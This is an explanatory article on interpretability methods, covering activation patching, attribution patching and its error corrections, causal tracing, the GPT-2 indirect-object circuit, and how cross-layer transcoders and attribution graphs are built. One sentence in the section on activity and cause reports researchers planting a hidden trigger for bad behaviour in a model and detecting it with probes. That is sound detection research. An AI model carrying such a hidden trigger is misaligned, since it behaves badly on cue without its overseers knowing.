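# Attribution graphs and activation patching as tools for explaining how language models reason

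## What would it take to explain why a language model gave an answer?

Activation patching and attribution graphs are two methods for tracing how a language model computes its output. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers design the training procedure, but they don't choose what each of the billions of numbers it produces will do. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to describe what those numbers do in terms people can understand, and they test their descriptions by altering the computation.

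In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But a model could also produce "Austin" without the intermediate step of Texas, if its training text held enough similar sentences to link "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

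On this prompt the two accounts predict the same output. More test questions would help somewhat, since a memorised link should fail on obscure towns, but they would not settle which account is right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical behaviour can compute it in radically different ways. Asking the model for its reasons is no better, because the reply is more predicted text and may or may not match the computation that produced "Austin".

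A useful explanation would name the intermediate steps and predict what happens if one of them changes, so that a test could show it to be wrong. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". If the answer depends on an internal representation of Texas, replacing that representation with the one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the answer comes directly from "Dallas", the replacement should have little effect. Lindsey and colleagues ran this test and concluded that the model uses both routes at once.

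### Three senses of "why"

People who ask why a model gave an answer may want different kinds of explanation. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to the input, to the training data and to the model's internal components. They observe that separate research communities have pursued these largely in isolation.

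Attribution to the input identifies which words in the prompt affected the answer. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the right answer, but replacing "Fact:" with "Note:" presumably changes nothing. Many methods automate this kind of comparison, though Barez and colleagues warn that they can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. These methods also can't show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because they rank only the words in the prompt, and "Texas" isn't one of them.

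Attribution to training data tries to identify which documents gave the model the ability. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the results, but this is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect with calculus. They might trace the link between Dallas and Austin to a set of pages on Texan geography, but this would not show whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step when it answers.

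Attribution to internal components means identifying which steps led from the prompt to the output. This is the main purpose of both activation patching and attribution graphs. They also help answer the question about input words, since both can trace an effect back to the token where it began. They cannot answer the question about training.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models in use are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Any number or list of numbers that the model computes along the way is called an activation.

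Each token position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In small models the list is hundreds of numbers long, and in large ones it can reach tens of thousands. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its result to what is already there. After *n* layers the residual stream at one position is therefore a plain sum:

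*h* = *e* + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + *a*₂ + *m*₂ + … + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

Here *e* is the embedding, *a*₁ is what attention adds in layer 1, *m*₁ is what the MLP adds in layer 1, and so on for later layers. The formula leaves out a rescaling step at each layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", so attention has to bring any information it needs from "capital" or "Dallas" to that position. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key and gives more weight to positions whose keys match better. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position. Queries and keys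 therefore determine which positions a head copies from, while values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable, so a full account of a head has to cover both.

The MLP layers work on one position at a time. An MLP expands that position's list of numbers, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, compresses the result back to the original length, and adds it to the residual stream. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Barez and colleagues credit MLP layers with much of the model's factual recall, so a step such as Dallas to Texas could plausibly happen there.

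After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. The computation from input tokens to logits is called a forward pass, and each pass yields a single token. To write a sentence, the model repeatedly appends the new token to the text and runs again.

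A model can therefore reason in two places. It can write out intermediate steps before its final answer, which is called chain of thought. The word "Texas" would then appear in the output and serve as input to later forward passes. The steps can also take place within one forward pass, as activations that are not written out. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question with its first word, so any step through Texas must have taken place within the forward pass that produced that word.

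### Why researchers turned from neurons to features

An unwritten step involving Texas would be easier to explain if one neuron responded to Texas and to nothing else. But most neurons that researchers examined in language models looked polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or under 2 per cent. That figure is discouraging, though GPT-4's limitations or the demand for a short explanation may account for some of the failures.

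The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts must share dimensions. They can do this with little error if they rarely occur together. Suppose a network stores the strengths of two concepts, "Texas" (*t*) and "poetry" (*p*), in one number, *h* = *t* − *p*, where neither strength is ever negative. To recover "Texas", it takes *h* when *h* is positive and zero otherwise; to recover "poetry", it does the same with −*h*. This fails only when both concepts are present, which hardly ever happens if each is rare. The nonlinear step, replacing negative values with zero, is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as two such concepts become rarer, the share of variance that this kind of readout fails to recover shrinks towards zero, whereas every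 purely linear readout fails to recover at least half.

Networks can learn arrangements like this by themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress artificial data with five independent properties into a two-dimensional layer and then reconstruct it. The networks represented only the two most important properties when the properties were common, but fitted in more when they were rare by using overlapping directions, which caused some interference. The researchers considered it very unclear what this implied for real language models.

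The caution was sensible, because polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In a layer with two neurons and two concepts, for example, "Texas" might raise both neurons while "capital" raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Shi and colleagues make the same point in terms of rotated directions, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

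Either way, the practical lesson was to look for patterns across many neurons. In the two-neuron layer, "both up" reliably means Texas, although neither neuron does on its own. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a direction or learned unit inside the model that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. The term is still loosely defined; Elhage, Hume and their co-authors weighed three working definitions and advised against settling on one too early. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* showed that the idea could be used in practice by splitting a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features. Learned features became the standard nodes of attribution graphs, although Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that MLP neurons are easier to interpret than commonly thought.

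### Activity and cause

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on the Dallas prompt and on nearly every other text about Texas. This correlation does not show that the model uses the feature to produce the answer "Austin", because the model may represent Texas without using that representation.

The same gap affects probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it. The probe may even have detected something that merely accompanies the property. Leftover information is to be expected in a residual stream, where additions persist until something cancels them. Detecting that information can be enough for a warning system, though not for an explanation. In one experiment that the survey describes,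 researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model, and simple probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly.

To show that a part of a model causes an answer, one has to change the part and see whether the answer changes. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, so suppressing whatever represents Texas should lower the score of "Austin". It is sufficient if inserting it into a run that lacked it makes the behaviour appear, so adding the Texas representation to a run on the Oakland prompt should raise that score. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale from mere presence to an explanation of the network's computation, and they hold that claims at the upper end require such an intervention.

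Activation patching is an intervention that runs the model on two prompts, such as one mentioning Dallas and one mentioning Oakland, copies a chosen activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

An attribution graph maps a model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes include input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. Researchers compute the graph on a replacement model, in which readable features stand in for the MLP layers, so explanations drawn from it are hypotheses that still need to be tested on the original model.

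In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath treat activation patching as a way to test a specific idea and attribution graphs as a way to come up with one. A researcher has to suspect that Texas is a step in the model's reasoning before designing a patching experiment around it, whereas a graph may reveal a step nobody had thought of.

Neither method usually finds a single cause, partly because of how the model computes its output. Apart from the rescaling, the logit for "Austin" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, which is itself a sum of everything the layers have added. Every attention head and every MLP layer therefore raises or lowers that logit, if only by a negligible amount. The embedding of the last token also has a direct path to the output that skips all the layers. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors suggest that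 this path helps to make "Obama" likely after "Barack".

The rest of the reason is what models learn. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, and often several routes of different lengths from the same source to the same target. They also found that a large share of any graph is "boring". When a model adds two numbers, for instance, many of the active features indicate only that the text is about numbers, or raise the score of numbers in general. The Dallas prompt must have similar features, which make the name of a city more likely than "a" or "located".

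Whether these routine contributions belong in the explanation depends on the question being asked. They account for most of why the model said "Austin" rather than "located", but they don't explain why it said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", since they contribute just as much on the Oakland prompt. "Why Austin?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the alternative, and anyone who sets up a patching experiment has to choose one before running the model.

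## How does activation patching work?

To ask why a model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", a researcher needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the answer under study, and the corrupted prompt differs from it in one detail that changes the answer. Here they could be the Dallas prompt and the same sentence about Oakland. It helps if both have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

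1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value. This might be the output of one attention head at the last token. All later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the corrupted answer towards the clean one.
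5. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

A common measure is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Researchers often rescale the result so that they can compare it across prompts:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

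A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The scores of different components do not have to add up to 1, because patching an early component also changes what later layers compute from it.

A patch can close even half the gap just by damaging the computation. If the damage gave both cities the same logit, the logit difference would be 0 and the score would be 0.33. With clean and corrupted logit differences of 3 and −3, the same damage would score 0.5. Nanda warns about this case in *Attribution Patching*, and the remedy is to look at the two logits separately.

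Measuring a patch's effect by probability distorts the comparison between components. The final residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds 2 to a logit adds roughly that much whatever the other components do. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the same addition can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when a patch changes the answer. The logit difference also cancels out contributions that raise both cities' logits equally.

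The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. Neither experiment would find a component that behaves the same in both runs, even if the model could not answer without it.

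Researchers usually patch large parts of the model's activations first, then smaller ones. Nanda patched the whole residual stream in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, one layer and one position at a time. The clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt had "Mary" in place of the second "John". In the early layers, patching made a difference only at the position of that replaced name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly to the last token. These results show where the information about the replaced name goes, but not what the model does with it. They would look the same whether the model works out that the name is a repeat before or after moving the information.

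### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The experiment described so far is called denoising. It puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the answer.

The two can give quite different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" only if both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising any one of the two embeddings, the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising finds only the neuron, since restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" missing. (When either of two parts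 would be enough alone, noising one of them shows nothing and denoising is the better tool.)

The neuron's clean value in this example already includes the results of everything the clean run computed before it. Patching a late activation can therefore restore an answer completely but show very little about how the model arrived at it.

### Ablation, path patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with one from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. Zeroing a head on the Dallas prompt would remove any information it contributed about Dallas, but also any information that the text is in English or that a city name comes next. If the answer then changes, any of these losses could be the reason. Zero may also be a value that later layers never normally receive. Noising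 with a well-chosen prompt avoids much of this. Some researchers call noising "resample ablation".

Path patching is narrower than ordinary patching. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so if patching head A changes the answer, A may have acted on the output directly or through head B. Path patching passes the changed value of A only to a chosen target, such as the output or B's queries, while everything else receives A's original value. Wang, Variengien and their co-authors introduced the technique in their study of GPT-2 small, described below. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised it to any number of paths, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

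Steering, by contrast, is used to push the model towards some behaviour. A researcher adds or amplifies a direction in the activations, at whatever strength works. If adding a "Texas" direction makes the model talk about Texas, this shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model relied on it to answer the original prompt.

### Estimating many patches at once

Every patch needs its own forward pass, which is manageable for a few hundred attention heads but soon becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights.

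Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let *f*(*a*) be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when one chosen activation has the value *a* and the rest of the model computes as usual. If *r* is the value in the corrupted run and *c* the value in the clean run, patching measures *f*(*c*) − *f*(*r*) by running the model. But if *f* is close to a straight line between *r* and *c*, its slope at *r* is enough:

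*f*(*c*) − *f*(*r*) ≈ (*c* − *r*) · ∇*f*(*r*)

The gradient ∇*f*(*r*) gives how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the activation increases. The estimated effect is therefore the difference between the activations (clean minus corrupted), multiplied entry by entry by the gradient on the corrupted run and summed.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (1.1, −0.2). The estimate is (3 − 1) × 1.1 + (1 − 2) × (−0.2) = 2.4. If this is the head from the first example, whose real patch raised the logit difference by 3, the estimated score is 2.4/6 = 0.4, compared with the actual score of 0.5.

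Using the gradient saves computation because one backward pass, the same procedure that developers use in training, computes it for every activation in the model at once. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch. For GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, Nanda calculated that patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much computation.

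### Where the estimate fails

The approximation is good only if the model behaves almost linearly between the corrupted value and the clean one. Attention weights are a common exception. When only one key changes, a head's attention weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, which is nearly flat at both ends. For example, if the query-key score is −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, the attention weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88. The slope at −6 is about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate of the rise is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. A component that redirects most of a head's attention would therefore look almost irrelevant.

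Linear estimates can also be inaccurate when a patch makes a large change. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but bad for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. The residual stream carries many features, and a linear estimate leaves out any effect that depends on two of them changing together. It also approximates each layer's rescaling step poorly when most of the stream changes.

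Kramár and colleagues focused on important components that the estimate misses. They reasoned that researchers can catch components that scored too high by checking the top of the ranking with real patches, but nobody checks the bottom. Their improved method, AtP\*, makes two corrections. First, for queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The second correction is for direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises a logit by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the estimate puts the indirect effect at −9.9, an error of 10 per cent, the total is 0.1. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's contribution blocked, and averages the sizes of the results, so that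 the two effects don't cancel in every pass.

In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other quick methods, and AtP\* needed even less. The tests covered only how the methods ranked components, not whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from non-linear steps throughout the later network. Curvature at the patched component itself hardly predicts the error, and a correction based on this local curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than making no correction. They also consider AtP\* too local a fix.

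Their own correction adds the next term of the approximation, which measures how much the gradient changes between *r* and *c*. If that term were 0.5 in the two-number example, the estimate would rise from 2.4 to 2.9, close to the true 3. When the ratio of the extra term to the first estimate (here 0.5/2.4, or about 0.2) is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. The extra term takes one more backward pass per component, so they suggest computing it only where an estimate looks doubtful. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

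### From components to connections

Researchers often want to know which components feed into which others. These connections are the edges in a graph of the model. There are far more edges than components, so patching edges one by one is even slower than patching components. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of an edge from A to B by multiplying the change in A's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to B's input. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges as the proposed circuit.

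Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patches, with ACDC, an automated search that uses real patches. They tested both against circuits that people had already worked out for three tasks. Edge attribution patching matched the known circuits better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. Yet on a task of completing Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and were on average too large by a factor of about two. A rough ranking was evidently good enough to pick out most of the right edges. Syed and colleagues suggest using edge attribution patching first, then running ACDC on the edges that remain.

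The method fails completely if the gradient of the metric is zero. One popular metric measures how far the model's whole output has moved from its unpatched output. Before anything is patched, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero.

Two later variants keep the same product but replace the gradient. EAP-IG, by Hanna and colleagues, uses the average gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. In the attention example above, some of those points would fall on the steep part of the curve. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a remedy for important edges that look weak because the gradient is near zero at the starting point. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes credit for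 the output backwards through the network, and reports a closer match to real patching.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used denoising, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, "The Space Needle", rather than by using a second prompt. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured the probability of "Seattle".

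Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject once its name is complete, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

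Meng and colleagues tested this by writing false facts into the model. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one MLP layer so that a given subject retrieves a different answer. Across 7,500 edits, the new answer was more probable than the true one almost every time on the original wording and 96.4 per cent of the time on paraphrases. For related subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, where tracing had found the strongest effects, and they took this as confirmation.

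This confirmation was weaker than it looked because the comparison used averages over many facts, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They repeated the comparison for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its own tracing effect is strongest. They found no such relation. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

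Tracing also did little to predict editing success for methods other than ROME and for other goals, such as erasing a fact. These tests matter because ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time, on average, at every layer except the last, which may leave tracing little to predict. Across all the methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

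So causal tracing does not predict where editing works. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, tracing may still correctly identify where the information passes during a run, but a successful edit is not evidence that it does.

The random noise has drawn criticism too. Meng and colleagues reported that their findings held under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that the model can recover the right answer with only slightly less noise. That evidence comes from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which recommends replacing the subject with different words instead of adding noise. It also gives tentative evidence that some forms of corruption make models behave abnormally, in which case the results might have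 little bearing on ordinary text.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

Causal tracing pointed to a region of the model, while Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a whole behaviour, from the input tokens to the output. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

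They worked backwards from the output. For each head they patched only the direct path to the logits, with values from sentences that had three unrelated names. A few heads in the late layers stood out. They then asked which earlier heads affected the queries of those heads, and so on back towards the input. The main route they found goes like this:

- At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
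- At the last token, S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) pick up this record and change the queries of the heads that come next, so that they pay less attention to "John".
- Name mover heads, also at the last token, attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the proposed roles separately. For instance, they simulated what the three name mover heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. These include backup heads, which take over if the name movers fail, and "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely.

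When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. This score doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score, probably in part because it left out heads that lower it. The researchers therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still agreed. They did when the heads were chosen at random or by class, but when the heads were chosen to expose a difference, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing parts that the model can use.

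Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

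Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. Nanda objects that the study covers only one kind of sentence, and that the same heads may do something else in other text. Heimersheim and Nanda show that even for this kind of sentence, the results depend on the corrupted prompt. For example, swapping the names' roles while keeping their places detects the position of the indirect object, and other changes do not. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of such prompts right, well below the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported. They counted only whether "Mary" beat "John", which may account for some of the gap. Their circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

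Wang and colleagues also left the role of the MLP layers unexplained. They found that the model could do the task with almost any single MLP layer removed, but not with all the MLP layers after the first removed. Even so, their circuit became a standard reference for scoring automated methods, including edge attribution patching. A method would therefore score lower for finding a real component that the original study missed.

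## How is an attribution graph built and read?

The circuit for choosing between two names consists of attention heads and doesn't explain what the MLP layers do. An attribution graph represents what those layers do in units that people can usually interpret. It also needs only one prompt, so researchers don't have to choose a corrupted version first.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already drawn circuits with features as nodes in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They took the features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains, but not how an MLP layer transforms it. A typical feature spans many neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so a feature's effect on the layer's output depends on what else is active. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects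 with gradients, extending attribution patching.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided the problem by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, which learns to produce the layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. A researcher can then trace a path through these features instead of through the neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to transcoders that span many layers.

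### Training a cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces all of a model's MLP layers, whereas an ordinary transcoder replaces only one. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

Let *x*ₖ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer *k* reads at one token position, and *y*ₖ the output of that MLP. The encoder *E*ₖ turns *x*ₖ into a list of feature activations *z*ₖ:

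*z*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ *x*ₖ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The value before this step is the feature's pre-activation. The transcoder's copy of the MLP output, *ŷ*ₖ, then adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to layer *k*:

*ŷ*ₖ = *D*₁ₖ *z*₁ + *D*₂ₖ *z*₂ + … + *D*ₖₖ *z*ₖ

A feature has one encoder vector, which is the direction it responds to, and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. For example, the decoder *D*₂ₖ holds the vector that each layer-2 feature writes to layer *k*.

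Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = Σₖ ‖*ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ᵢ‖ · *z*ᵢ)

The first sum is the squared copying error over all layers. The second is a sparsity penalty over all features, where ‖*d*ᵢ‖ is the combined length of feature *i*'s decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The constant *c* sets how sharply the penalty rises, and λ sets its weight in the total. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which makes the result easier to read but usually a worse copy.

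Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest Haiku CLT, an average of 235 features were active on each token, fewer than one in 100,000. Its normalised copying error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model.

Some layers are much harder to copy than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed ten active features in every layer, the copy missed over 40 per cent of the variance in layers 15 to 19 but under 4 per cent in the last layer. They then kept the same total of 360 active features per token but let the strongest ones come from any layer. Training moved features from the last layers to the middle ones, and the average share of variance missed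 fell slightly, from 27.64 to 27.07 per cent. With the standard JumpReLU recipe, the average was 32.17 per cent, and 41 per cent of the features had stopped activating.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

Substituting the transcoder's copies for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model, whose attention layers work as before. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for the 18-layer model on varied text and found that, with the largest CLT, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The test was fairly demanding, because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. But copying errors also build up, because an error in one layer gives the next layer's features inputs unlike those they were trained on.

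A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining one particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and make two changes to the replacement:

1. They freeze the attention patterns, and the denominators used in each layer's rescaling step, at the values from the original run.
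2. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's copy. If the real output is (2.0, −1.0) and the copy is (1.7, −0.8), they add (0.3, −0.2) as a constant.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The second step guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Even a transcoder that produced only zeros would match perfectly after correction, because the errors would make up the whole difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Changing the prompt or an activation can therefore make the two models behave differently.

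### What an edge measures

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors, and the candidate next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain what produces the errors.

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is the source's activation times a weight:

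edge(*s* → *t*) = *z*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

The weight *w*ₛₜ adds up every linear path from what the source writes to what the target reads:

*w*ₛₜ = Σₖ *d*ₛₖ · *J*ₖ · *e*ₜ

Here *d*ₛₖ is the source's decoder vector for layer *k*, and *e*ₜ is the target's encoder vector. *J*ₖ describes how a vector written at layer *k* reaches the target's layer and position, by staying in the residual stream or passing through attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The sum excludes paths through other features, because those features have their own edges.

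Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" affects a feature at the last token of the prompt. The two are at different positions, so every path between them goes through attention. One head gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.5, and the vector it copies would raise the target by 1.2 at full attention, so this path contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. A second head has an attention weight of 0.3 and would raise the target by 1.0 at full attention, so it contributes 0.3. The two contributions add up to 0.9. If the source feature's activation is 2.0, the edge is 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8.

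The calculation is this simple only because attention is frozen. Otherwise, a change in the source could also change where the heads attend, and the effect would no longer be proportional to the source's activation. Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what the heads carried between positions but not why they attended where they did.

A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose the target is a feature that promotes tokens beginning with "DA", and that it has four inputs:

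| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" feature | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| "Analytics" feature | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Feature for ordinary prose | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |

The pre-activation is 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.7. If the target feature's threshold is 1.0, its activation is also 2.7. Without the "Analytics" feature the sum would be 1.5, and the target would be less active but still on. Without the "Digital" feature it would be 0.9, just under the threshold, and the target would switch off. The negative edge is an input that reduces the target's pre-activation. The 0.4 from the error node is real input that the graph cannot explain.

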